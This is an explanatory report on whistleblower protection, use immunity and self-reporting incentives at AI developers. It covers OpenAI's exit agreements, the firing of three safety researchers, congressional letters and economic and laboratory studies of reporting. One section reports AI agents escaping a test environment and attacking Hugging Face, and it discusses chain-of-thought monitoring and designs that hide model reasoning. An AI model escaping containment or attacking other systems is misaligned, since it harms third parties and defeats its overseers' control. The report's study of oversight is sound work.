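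An independent reviewer could easily settle whether the brainstorming document contained anything confidential by comparing it with what OpenAI had already published. OpenAI's motive is harder to establish, because both accounts could be true. Aschenbrenner may have broken a rule, and OpenAI may have looked for the breach only because his memo had embarrassed it.

A ban on retaliation is meant for that situation, though he would have had to prove why the search began. Basic use immunity would not have helped him, because in his memo he criticised the company and admitted no wrongdoing of his own. Derivative-use immunity might have helped if it covered evidence from any search that the memo prompted. Few companies would promise that much, because an employee who expected an investigation could send the board a critical memo and then claim protection for whatever investigators found.

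### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

Two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, wrote to Altman that OpenAI had routinely used non-disparagement clauses to stop employees from criticising it for the rest of their lives. Departing employees who broke the clause would lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, quit in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly. He said he gave up equity so that he could criticise the company later.

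Protecting internal reports would not have solved this problem, because the clause applied after employees left. Either OpenAI had to drop the clause, or a law had to make it unenforceable against safety warnings. Former employees are valuable witnesses because their old managers can no longer dismiss them, but the threat to their equity gave OpenAI another way to keep them quiet.

Like OpenAI, Facebook's owner Meta has restrained a critic by contract. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, wrote *Careless People*, a book about the company. Transformer reports that Meta enforced an arbitration clause that barred her from promoting it, and that the restriction still applied in late 2025.

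On 4 June 2024 more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). They wanted staff to be able to raise concerns inside the company and in public without fear of retaliation (The Star, *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks*, 2024). Protection from retaliation would do less for an employee who needs to report her own mistake.

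The signatories had some reason to distrust internal inquiries. After Altman's brief removal, an investigation concluded that his conduct did not require the board to dismiss him, and he rejoined the board in March 2024. According to Transformer, The Washington Post reported that employees could not give those investigators information confidentially. Even an outside investigator who is independent of management can miss a great deal if every witness worries about who will learn what they said.

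In July 2024 insiders also complained that OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements appeared to require staff to ask permission before raising concerns with regulators. OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to bar such disclosures. Grassley (2024) asked the company whether it had removed the restrictive terms, how many requests employees had made since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had allowed each one. A full answer would have shown how often staff try to report and how often the company stops them, which individual cases cannot show.

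OpenAI published its reporting policy that October, though its anonymous line was older than the open letter.

### Two warnings before the Hugging Face hack

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Two OpenAI employees had warned executives months earlier that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly in testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

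This account is third-hand. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter to Altman from 20 House Democrats, who cite The New York Times. The lawmakers also say that OpenAI left the warnings out of its reply to an earlier letter about the hack.

Nothing in the account suggests that OpenAI punished the two employees. They warned people with the power to act, who apparently understood and decided that speed mattered more. A ban on retaliation or use immunity would have made no difference. The employees needed a reviewer outside the chain of command who could judge whether the monitoring was adequate and delay a test if it was not.

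There is some evidence that better monitoring would have helped. OpenAI said in October that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. This is a generous test, because OpenAI already knew what had happened. But 30 hours is long enough that even a much weaker monitor might have given staff time to stop the agents.

A court may eventually examine how OpenAI responded to the warning signs. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company, claiming that it had created a public nuisance and broken the state's Unfair Competition Law. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he alleges OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and that he blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has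 identified. If the case proceeds, the state could seek the messages between the two employees and the executives, which would be much better evidence than a letter citing a newspaper.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at another company, Anthropic, publicly resigned in response to the hack, days after METR reported on it. He warned that some AI researchers saw a meaningful chance of their products wiping out humanity. Resigning let him speak without fear of dismissal but ended his access to the systems that worried him.

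### What Korbak, Balesni and Wang had been doing

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The fullest public account is a Wall Street Journal reconstruction that Hindustan Times republished.

All three had worked on a 2025 paper about monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. In 2026 they raised concerns inside OpenAI about possible new designs that would let models do more of this reasoning without writing it down. That would make it harder to notice a model planning something it should not do.

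Balesni posted in an internal chat channel with about two dozen members, including OpenAI's chief scientist. He shared a proposal by Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, that companies avoid such designs. In August Balesni and some colleagues wrote a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says he also shared it with Greenblatt after removing company secrets, and that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt.

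Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack. He argued internally that METR would not get enough access, while Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. METR then hired Greenblatt to help it analyse the logs. Korbak wrote to Greenblatt on OpenAI's own chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

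Greenblatt was now both an approved investigator and a prominent critic of the designs that OpenAI wanted to keep secret. A technical message from Korbak to Greenblatt could be part of Korbak's job or a serious leak, depending on its contents and which of Greenblatt's roles it concerned.

### The phone inspections and the dismissals

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's latest model, used a new technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. Within weeks OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him.

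The investigators found that some of the researchers had set those messages to disappear. About a week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them. Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak. The researchers deny it too and say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni each describe a different reason for the dismissal. The table draws on the Journal's reporting and on the letter the three published on 8 October, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

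| Researcher | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Contact with a third party through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies as they then stood |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything |
| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | OpenAI failed to remove access she no longer needed, and she opened one sensitive email by accident |

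OpenAI's public explanations are less specific. OpenAI first accused the researchers of violating policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", in a statement quoted by thezvi. It then told NPR that they had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). On 9 October it said its investigation had found a significant breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter", according to Financial Express. It added that it does not dismiss employees for raising concerns and never has.

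None of these statements identifies a document, a recipient or a date. OpenAI says it generally keeps individual employment matters private, which is a reasonable rule and may protect the researchers as well as the company. But Korbak says he did not get the details in private either. He wrote that OpenAI told him its reason but put nothing in writing, so he had no specific accusation to answer.

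The researchers' messages were set to disappear, so OpenAI cannot read the deleted ones and the researchers cannot use them to prove their innocence. Korbak calls the disappearing-message setting a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. OpenAI says that it had not approved Signal, but that Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals.

Clear rules on outside contact could have prevented much of this dispute. The three write that OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation, whereas OpenAI says its policies were clear. An independent reviewer could check both claims against the dated policies and the instructions managers gave Korbak. OpenAI's claim would be hard to defend if it had given him no written instructions on which app to use with METR, how long to keep messages or which subjects to avoid. If it had given him those instructions,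 he would have had little excuse for ignoring them.

### Why the motive is hard to establish

Korbak believes OpenAI fired him because he had spent months warning that the company was losing its ability to monitor its agents' thinking, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni called the firings pretextual. He later wrote that part of him wished the explanation were only "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

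Critics have emphasized the timing of the dismissals. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, 2026) notes that OpenAI's president signed a White House accord on 29 September that committed companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. OpenAI fired the three two days later. The timing makes the company look inconsistent, but it is weak evidence of motive, because the security team had inspected the phones about a week before the dismissals and so before the signing. The leak probably prompted the investigation, but it does not explain why OpenAI then dismissed these three.

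The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treated other people in similar positions. Its investigators also questioned other employees. If some of those employees had used disappearing messages with outsiders and kept their jobs, the researchers' account would become more plausible. The company's account would become more plausible if OpenAI fires anyone who does this, including people who have never criticised it. Only someone with access to the investigation files could make that comparison.

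A lawsuit under California's SB 53 could make part of it public. If the researchers showed that the act covered their internal warnings and that those warnings contributed to the dismissals, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired them anyway. The act is more likely to cover the warnings to managers than Korbak's messages to an outside evaluator. The three do not appear to have sued.

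Use immunity would have done little for Korbak or Balesni, because their messages to Greenblatt were not statements to a protected channel and OpenAI found them on the researchers' phones. An independent finding on what they had shared would have helped them more.

Their letter went to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, whose members could have asked for an inquiry into the dismissals. It urged OpenAI to honour its commitment to outside auditors, keep its models monitorable and preserve open discussion with outside researchers. But it did not ask for an inquiry or for the researchers' jobs back, so OpenAI could agree strongly with all three recommendations without addressing the accusations.

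### Wang's report of her own mistake

Wang's case is the closest public example of a self-implicating report at an AI company. By her account, an executive had given her access to their email for recruiting, and she asked OpenAI to remove it when she no longer needed it, nearly a year before her dismissal. The IT department did not remove it, and she could not do so herself. Her mail program mixed the executive's messages with her own without marking which was which.

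In September 2026 she clicked on a sensitive message meant for the executive. She says she told the executive within minutes, asked IT again to remove her access and did not share the contents with anyone. OpenAI then fired her, she says, for repeatedly accessing the executive's email.

An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no issue with the access itself. That is hard to reconcile with the reason Wang says she was given and with the word "accessing" in OpenAI's first statement. OpenAI may mean that it objected to something Wang did with the information, but it has not said what that was, and Wang denies sharing any.

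As with the engineer's server log, how much immunity would help Wang depends on what OpenAI already knew when she reported the click. Security staff may already have found a pattern in the mail logs. The combined inbox might explain that, since each message she opened from the executive's account could look like another visit. An independent reviewer could have checked this with the IT department.

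Wang also reported to the person whose email she had read, with no known agreement about how OpenAI could use the report. A protected channel would have set those terms in advance. OpenAI says it is "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, and if Wang's account is complete, hers was one. Even if OpenAI had another good reason to fire her, her colleagues know only that she reported an accidental click within minutes and lost her job soon afterwards. An employee who makes a similar mistake now has an obvious reason not to report it.

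### Evidence that the dismissals silenced colleagues

Most of the evidence for a chilling effect comes from the researchers themselves. Korbak told the Journal that his former colleagues say they are afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. Wang has said she worries that employees will be too afraid to tell auditors what is really going on. Both have a stake in the dispute, and nobody else can check Korbak's account of private conversations.

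The lack of named witnesses is only a weak reason to doubt claims that employees are afraid, because frightened employees are unlikely to say so under their own names. In October, thezvi noted that people at OpenAI had not commented on the dismissals. Their silence is consistent with fear, but people also have ordinary reasons not to discuss why a colleague lost a job.

Some insiders have kept talking to the press. In late November, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic, who described unreleased models that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release. The sources were anonymous, so their accounts are weak evidence of whether staff still trust internal channels or approved evaluators. If OpenAI has made staff nervous about authorised outsiders, it may have pushed some of them towards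 the press, which a leak investigation is supposed to prevent.

A better test would compare the number and seriousness of reports to OpenAI's internal channels before and after 1 October, but OpenAI has not published these figures. The comparison would also need care, because the summer's incidents gave staff more to report and the publicity may have reminded them that the channels exist.

### Questions from Congress and new limits on outside contact

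In their letter of 29 October, the 20 House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. Constantin reports that they wanted answers to 11 sets of questions by 13 November. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply.

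On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Altman had pledged in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access, but thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fall short of that. They do provide some of the written rules on outside contact that the three researchers had asked for. The rules are restrictive, at least for Apollo, which Balesni helped found before he joined OpenAI.

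OpenAI approves a list of employees who may speak with Apollo. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, OpenAI must be involved before any substantive conversation, according to an NPR report carried by Head Topics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak with people who are not on the list. That helps an assessor who already knows whom to ask for, but does little for an employee who wants to raise a concern quietly.

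Apollo also cannot publish information from its conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The requirement for independent proof resembles derivative-use immunity, but it protects OpenAI from publication and does not protect the employee from discipline. To get an attestation, Apollo would presumably have to tell OpenAI what it had heard.

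These terms would not work well for the engineer who left internet access on during her overnight test. If she is not on the list, OpenAI could learn that she wants to talk before she has told Apollo anything of substance, and before anyone has promised that what she says won't be used against her.

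## A model of when staff report and when immunity weakens deterrence

The engineer who left internet access on overnight already risks punishment if she says nothing, because somebody may find the log. Her decision depends on how much reporting would add to that risk. The model below, which is this reference's own illustration, compares the two risks using invented numbers.

### The reporting decision

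Let S be the size of the punishment, on a scale where dismissal is 100. If the engineer stays silent, the company finds and punishes her breach with probability p, so her expected punishment is pS. If she reports, the company can prove the breach with probability q, and her expected punishment is qS. Reporting is also worth v to her, perhaps because the company will close the route that the agent used. It costs her c, which includes time, embarrassment and any retaliation. She reports if

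v − c > (q − p)S

The left side is her net benefit from reporting, and the right side is the extra punishment she expects if she reports, which immunity reduces by lowering q. If S = 100, p = 0.2 and v − c = 5, she reports only if q is below 0.25.

| Protection | q | Extra expected punishment if she reports | Her choice | Expected punishment, given her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 80 | Silent | 20 |
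| Use immunity for her statement only | 0.6 | 40 | Silent | 20 |
| Derivative-use immunity, no taint | 0.2 | 0 | Reports | 20 |
| Derivative-use immunity, with taint | 0.05 | −15 | Reports | 5 |
| Transactional immunity | 0 | −20 | Reports | 0 |

Her risk is 0.6 under plain use immunity because, in the modeled workplace, following up her statement usually turns up a log or a colleague's account. Derivative-use immunity leaves her risk at 0.2, the same as if she had kept quiet, and taint lowers it further.

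Without protection, or with protection for her statement alone, the engineer keeps quiet and still faces an expected punishment of 20. She reports under the other three arrangements, but her expected punishment stays at 20 only under derivative-use immunity without taint. If skipping the safety step saves her trouble worth 10, she follows the rule when the expected punishment is 20 and breaks it when it is 5 or zero.

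Even untainted derivative-use immunity weakens deterrence slightly. She gains 5 by reporting, so she now loses 15 overall from a breach, and someone who values the shortcut at 17 would take it. This seems a small loss of deterrence in exchange for hearing about the breach.

A more serious problem is that derivative-use immunity only removes the penalty for reporting, so she still needs a reason to report. If reporting is a nuisance that brings her no benefit, and v − c is −5, she stays silent under derivative-use immunity and reports only under transactional immunity or with taint. But an employee whose net benefit from reporting exceeds 40 would report even if only her statement were protected.

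She also has to believe the promise. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that the company will break it and use her statement against her. Her estimate of q then rises from 0.2 to 0.28, which adds 8 to her expected punishment, so she stays silent. To report, she has to be about 94% sure that the company will keep its word. Under transactional immunity 75% is enough, because she gains more if the company does. After OpenAI dismissed Wang, few of Wang's former colleagues are likely to be 94% sure that it would keep such a promise.

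### Reporting in order to spoil the evidence

An employee who hears that security staff are about to check the logs has a different reason to report. Her chance of punishment may have risen to 0.9. If she reports first and taint reduces the company's chance of proving the breach to 0.05, her expected punishment falls from 90 to 5. She gains this even if security staff would have learned everything in her report by the end of the week. She might also mention every other rule she has broken, to make the evidence of those breaches suspect too.

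The company can limit this by sealing a dated record of existing evidence before the interview, so that nobody can alter it. If the sealed material would prove the breach with probability 0.6, reporting saves the employee at most 30 of the original 90. The remaining 30 percentage points of probability come from evidence that investigators had not yet collected. To keep that evidence usable too, the company could record the searches it has planned and count their results as independent. The reviewer should also confine the interview to the incident, so that the employee cannot use it to protect herself on unrelated matters.

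These precautions protect the deterrent only if the company takes them every time. If security staff seal the evidence only when they suspect a strategic report, they have to guess at motives, and they will miss cases where they didn't know the employee had been tipped off. US prosecutors, who have far more practice at keeping evidence separate, have lost cases because immunized testimony tainted their evidence.

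### Kaplow and Shavell on confession

The standard economic theory of self-reporting is about leniency rather than immunity. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) model an authority that examines people at random with probability p, at a cost, and always learns whether the person it examines committed a harmful act. Anyone caught pays a sanction s, while anyone who confesses beforehand pays r and avoids examination. In the basic version, people are indifferent to risk and commit the act when its benefit to them exceeds the sanction they expect.

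A violator confesses if r is no more than ps. The authority can obtain confessions without encouraging violations by setting r equal to ps, because the average penalty for breaking the rule is then the same whether or not the violator confesses. The authority also saves the cost of examining those who have confessed. Kaplow and Shavell suggest that employers could do the same for staff who admit to drug use or pilfering, which would reduce the need to police and dismiss them.

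With the engineer's numbers, ps is 20. A developer could dismiss people it catches and give those who come forward a much smaller penalty, such as a formal warning, if staff regard the warning as about a fifth as bad as dismissal. Untainted derivative-use immunity also gives her an expected punishment of 20, but by a different method, and each has advantages.

To set a fixed penalty, the company has to estimate p, which differs between employees. Some violators know they are unlikely to be caught, and Kaplow and Shavell give this as a reason people fail to confess in practice. An engineer who knows that the system kept no log might put her risk at 2% and refuse a guaranteed penalty of 20. Derivative-use immunity adjusts to her case automatically, because the company can punish her only on evidence it would have had without her report.

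A fixed penalty gives staff certainty. Kaplow and Shavell count this as a benefit in itself for people who dislike risk, because confessing ends their uncertainty about whether they will be caught. With immunity, the engineer still has to wait to see whether a routine audit finds her log. A fixed penalty also avoids disputes about whether evidence is tainted, because the company does not need separate evidence against someone who has accepted a warning. It is probably the better option for minor breaches, and a company could offer both.

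The authority in the theory saves on examinations, but a company that grants immunity does not, because it has to keep auditing the people who report to stop their chance of punishment from falling below p. The company gains safety information instead. Kaplow and Shavell mention this kind of benefit only in a footnote, which says that early news of a toxic spill may help people limit the damage. For an AI developer, this information would be the main reason to have the channel, and it could justify somewhat weaker deterrence than the theory recommends.

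### Half-confessions, audits and groups

Someone may admit a small breach to hide a large one. Kaplow and Shavell handle this by extending the model to several harmful acts. The authority examines people who admit nothing most often, those who admit a minor act less often, and those who admit the worst act not at all. It imposes the heaviest possible sanction for lying and only the agreed penalty for telling the truth.

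Suppose a person loses 20 by confessing to the worst act and 10 by confessing to a lesser one. Under their formula, the authority examines 20% of people who admit nothing and about 11% of those who admit only the lesser act. Someone hiding the worst act then expects to lose 20 whether they admit nothing or only the lesser act. A review channel could apply this by checking a sample of reports against the logs and withdrawing immunity from anyone who deliberately lied. Its rules should state clearly that honest mistakes and incomplete memories do not count as lies.

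A company that offers leniency still needs to look for breaches. If it never detects any, p is zero, and staff will confess only if the fixed penalty for confessing is also zero. Companies may be tempted to cut back their audits once staff start reporting. *Self-Reporting, Investigation, and Evidentiary Standards* (Gerlach 2013) analyses an authority that cannot commit in advance to how hard it will investigate, and finds that better incentives to report go with less investigation. An authority that expects most violators to confess has little reason to pursue the silent ones, which makes silence safer. In Gerlach's model, violators are certain to report only if the authority offers full amnesty.

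The same problem could arise at an AI developer whose security team always has something more urgent to do. The board could reduce it by requiring a minimum number of log audits each month, however many reports come in. Gerlach also finds that self-reporting schemes are inefficient when the harm from an act is high, which supports excluding the worst conduct from immunity. But early warning is most valuable to a developer when an incident is most dangerous. An exclusion based on intent to cause harm would be better than one based on the amount of harm, because the engineer cannot know, when she reports, how much damage her agent has done.

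Processing reports costs money too. In Kaplow and Shavell's version with administrative costs, when p is 0.2, self-reporting saves money only if an examination costs more than four times as much as processing a confession. A company that invited staff to confess every late form would waste the reviewer's time. Staff also cannot confess to something they don't know about, so immunity would not have helped the engineer if she had never noticed the outside connection.

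Breaches at AI developers often involve several people. Landeo and Spier extend the theory to groups and find that "ordered leniency", which makes the reduction in penalty depend on who reports first, can improve welfare. Once one member of a team has reported, the next is in a worse position, because the first person's statement can be used against her even if she has use immunity. This encourages colleagues to report quickly, though an engineer who doesn't want to get a friend dismissed may be less willing to report.

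The weakest part of Kaplow and Shavell's theory is its assumption that the authority aims to maximise social welfare. A developer in that role may prefer not to know about a breach that it would have to report to California. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) examines a similar problem in companies that could test their own compliance with environmental rules. Commentators believe that such companies test too rarely because they fear that others will use the findings against them. A developer with the same fear might offer staff generous immunity but give the reviewer too few people to follow up their reports. The reviewer's independence is therefore important for ensuring that the reports are used honestly, as well as for protecting the people who make them.

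### Reporters who have done nothing wrong

For an employee who has broken no rule, S is zero. The right side of the inequality is then zero whatever the value of q, so she reports if v exceeds c, with or without immunity. Retaliation can still deter her, because it is part of c. In the cases reviewed in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026), 57–67% of whistleblowers suffered retaliation, including 20–30% who lost their jobs unjustly. Like the publicised AI cases, these cases probably overstate the risk of retaliation for an ordinary internal report.

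Confidentiality can reduce that risk, but the reviewer's actions may reveal that somebody reported. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró I Miquel, 2019) models a principal who decides whether to intervene, an agent who may be misbehaving, and a monitor who can warn the principal but cannot prove that the warning is true. In a company, these could be the reviewer, a manager and an employee. The manager can credibly threaten to retaliate against the employee if the reviewer intervenes.

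If the reviewer investigates after every report and never otherwise, the manager knows from any investigation that someone reported. He can therefore threaten to punish the employee if an investigation begins. If the threat works, she stays silent, no investigation takes place, and he never has to punish her. Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that a principal who responds too closely to warnings stops receiving them, so a successful policy has to make interventions depend less closely on warnings.

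A reviewer can protect staff who report without ignoring any reports. Suppose that 10 of a company's 100 teams each send a report, and the reviewer investigates all of them plus 30% of the other 90. That makes 37 investigations, of which 27 were not prompted by a report. A manager who punishes his staff whenever an investigation begins will usually punish people who said nothing, and he may lose good staff or face complaints as a result. This protection requires 27 extra investigations, although some of them will find problems that nobody reported.

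Blurring works mainly by making threats more burdensome for the manager. Ignoring some reports at random lowers the chance that a report triggers retaliation, but also the chance that it fixes the problem, so an employee who cares only about the fix may be no more willing to report. It would also be reckless when an agent is attacking someone else's computers. Extra routine investigations are a better way to protect people who report, and urgent cases should get an immediate response even if that exposes the source.

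Chassang and Padró i Miquel also show that a principal can evaluate a policy using warnings that nobody can verify, as long as the evaluation accounts for how the policy changes what people report. For example, a company that receives no complaints about a manager cannot infer that he behaves well, because he may have intimidated his staff into silence.

*Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (Richter and Kusner, 2026) applies this idea to AI governance and measures the protection it gives. In the paper's model, an outside auditor receives confidential reports about several organisations, or about teams within one, and chooses which to audit next. The people under audit know the auditor's method and see every choice. The measure, δ, is the most that one report can change the probability of any pattern of audits. If δ is 0.1, seeing the audits improves anyone's chance of correctly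 guessing whether a particular report exists by at most 5 percentage points. The 100-team example gives much weaker protection, because a report raises a team's chance of investigation from 30% to 100%.

They find that a simple form of randomisation performs badly at this level. The auditor sometimes chooses a target at random and otherwise audits the one with the most reports. With ten targets and δ at 0.1, the auditor has to choose at random at least 89% of the time, and so misses the most-reported target at least 80% of the time. An auditor who ignored the reports would miss it 90% of the time.

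Richter and Kusner propose adding random noise to a running count of reports for each target and auditing the one with the highest noisy count. Once a target has many more reports than the others, the noise rarely keeps the auditor from choosing it. In their simulations this performed much better than the simpler method, though they had no data from real audits. The design depends on the auditor keeping the reports secret, and it does not protect a reporter whom colleagues can identify from access logs or the narrow scope of an audit.

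The guarantee also limits what a lone reporter can achieve. With δ at 0.1, one report can raise the chance of an audit by no more than 10 percentage points, however serious the danger. This may suit a regulator looking for companies with persistent problems, but it would be a poor rule for a channel that might receive only one engineer's warning about a model due for release next week.

Pei and Strulovici (2019), in *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, show that several complaints about the same person can fail to make up for a lack of proof when the punishment is very large compared with what the offender gains. The offender then has a reason to avoid wronging several people at once, so a real victim may have no fellow victims to support her. Each person is also more willing to report if she expects others to do so. Together, these pressures can make the reports almost uninformative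 and crime more likely. One of the paper's remedies is to reduce the punishment. For a company, this is an argument for giving the reviewer options short of dismissal when a manager suppresses a warning.

### Concerns that break no rule

All of these theories assume there is a fact to report. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, a person either did or did not commit a harmful act, and an examination can reveal which. Chassang and Padró i Miquel drop the assumption that the principal can verify the warning, but their agent is still either misbehaving or behaving properly. But a researcher who thinks the monitoring on a new model is too weak may be disputing a decision that the right people made by the right process. An investigation could establish everything that happened and still leave the disagreement unresolved.

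As *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* points out, experts disagree so much about AI risk that an employee may struggle to prove the "substantial and specific danger" that a US law for government contractors requires. A standard that required only a reasonable belief in the danger would help an employee whose company retaliated, but it would not help a reviewer decide whether to delay a release.

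Punishing false reports would not solve the problem either. In the self-reporting theory, a heavy sanction for lying keeps people truthful with little downside, because each person knows what they did. But a researcher who warns of a danger that never appears has not lied, and she may have been right to warn if the danger was unlikely but severe. Penalising her would discourage the next person with a similar doubt. If the company never penalises mistaken warnings, though, it will get some from staff who simply dislike a decision, so it needs a reviewer competent enough to reject those quickly.

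For concerns of this kind, v matters more than q. Suppose the researcher values a better decision at 100 and puts the burden of reporting at 10. If she sees only a 5% chance that anyone will reconsider, reporting is worth 5 to her and she stays silent. At 20%, it is worth 20 and she reports. A reviewer with the expertise to judge the monitoring and the power to delay the release could raise her estimate from 5% to 20% without any change in her legal protection.

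If the researcher approved the monitoring herself and has since changed her mind, she has broken no rule, but her manager may now doubt her judgement. Use immunity would help her much less with a performance rating than in a disciplinary case, because a manager needs no proof to mark her down. To protect her, the company would also have to ban the use of her statement in ratings and promotions, and even then a manager who had read it could lower her rating and give another reason.

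## Experiments on protection, leniency and deniable reports

In an experiment, researchers can see every breach, including the ones nobody reports. Company records omit unreported breaches, so they are a poor guide to whether a promise of protection encourages misconduct. No published experiment appears to have tested use immunity. The closest ones have tested a ban on dismissing people who report, leniency for wrongdoers who report their own group, and a survey method that hides who complained.

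| Setting | What the researchers varied | Had the reporter done wrong? | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers and employees in a Hamburg laboratory | Whether an employer could dismiss someone who reported | No | True and false reports, investigations, misconduct |
| Price-fixing groups in laboratories in Stockholm and Rome | Fines, leniency and rewards | Yes | Groups formed, prices |
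| Phone survey of garment workers in Bangladesh | Whether a computer turned some "no" answers into complaints | No | Share of workers reporting harassment |

Only participants in the price-fixing experiment had an offence of their own to confess. The other two experiments are about reporters' fear of retaliation.

### A ban on dismissal in the laboratory

For *Whistleblower Protection* (2020), Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider recruited about 650 people, nearly all of them students at the University of Hamburg, to play a game in groups of four. One player, the employer, could gain 50 points by harming a bystander but was fined 60 if caught. An employee saw what the employer had done and could ask a prosecutor to investigate. The prosecutor knew only whether the employee had reported, but an investigation always revealed the truth. The employer could then dismiss the employee, who would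 lose a 40-point wage.

Employees were randomly assigned to be strong or weak performers, and an employer earned more by keeping strong performers and replacing weak ones. Without protection, employers dismissed nearly all the weak performers, whether they reported or not. They dismissed 30% of strong performers who reported and 1% of those who didn't, so some employers were willing to lose money to retaliate.

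In the main comparison, 120 people played without protection and 120 played under a rule that no employer could dismiss an employee who had reported, even falsely.

| Outcome | No protection | Ban on dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Strong performers reporting real misconduct | 64% | 89% |
| Weak performers reporting real misconduct | 76% | 97% |
| Strong performers reporting when nothing had happened | 14% | 38% |
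| Weak performers reporting when nothing had happened | 23% | 81% |
| Reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% |
| Misconduct that went undetected | 29% | 38% |

The ban raised true reports by 21 to 25 percentage points, but among weak performers it raised false reports by 58 points. Weak performers had an obvious motive, since any report saved their jobs. Strong performers lacked this motive because employers almost never dismissed them if they kept quiet, yet over a third of them also made false reports. The laboratory setting probably explains some of this. The instructions called misconduct "triangle" and reporting "asking the prosecutor to trigger an investigation", so a false report carried no penalty and little stigma.

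False reports are hard to count outside the laboratory. Mechtenberg and colleagues note that the US agency handling many whistleblower cases dismissed 56% of the 27,921 it decided between 2006 and 2016. This percentage doesn't measure how many reports were false, because a true complaint can fail for lack of proof.

Use immunity would give a weak performer much less reason to make a false report, because her employer could still dismiss her for poor work using evidence unrelated to her report. The false reports in Hamburg are therefore an argument against promising job security to everyone who reports, and for a narrower promise about how the company may use a person's words.

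### How prosecutors responded

Compared with doing nothing, a prosecutor gained 10 points by investigating a guilty employer and lost 20 by investigating an innocent one. A prosecutor who cared only about money should therefore have investigated if a report was more than two-thirds likely to be true. Without protection, 71% of reports were true, so such a prosecutor should have investigated all of them. Under the ban, only 58% were true, so the same prosecutor should have investigated none. Prosecutors still investigated 65% of reports under the ban, perhaps because catching the employer also reduced the bystander's loss.

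Prosecutors seem to have distrusted protected reports even when those reports were reliable, so false reports don't fully explain why prosecutors became less responsive. In another version, employees received protection only if an investigation confirmed the misconduct. Weak performers then made false reports 19% of the time, compared with 72% when any investigation was enough to protect them, and true reports hardly changed. With proof required, 76% of reports were true, a higher share than without protection. Prosecutors still investigated only 79% of reports, the same share as when any investigation brought protection, compared with 93% without protection.

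This result changed the study's conclusion. In an earlier version, *Whistle-Blower Protection*, Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2017) concluded that stricter protection reduced the damage false reports did to investigation and deterrence. In the 2020 version, stricter protection makes reports more informative but does not improve detection.

Requiring proof would also work badly in a company. Employees in the game always knew whether misconduct had occurred, and an investigation settled the matter at once, but real cases can take years. Mechtenberg and colleagues cite a German geriatric nurse who was fired after truthfully reporting her employer. Several German courts upheld the dismissal, and she won only at the European Court of Human Rights. An AI researcher with an honest doubt about a model's monitoring might never be able to prove she was right, so under such a rule she would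 be wise to keep quiet.

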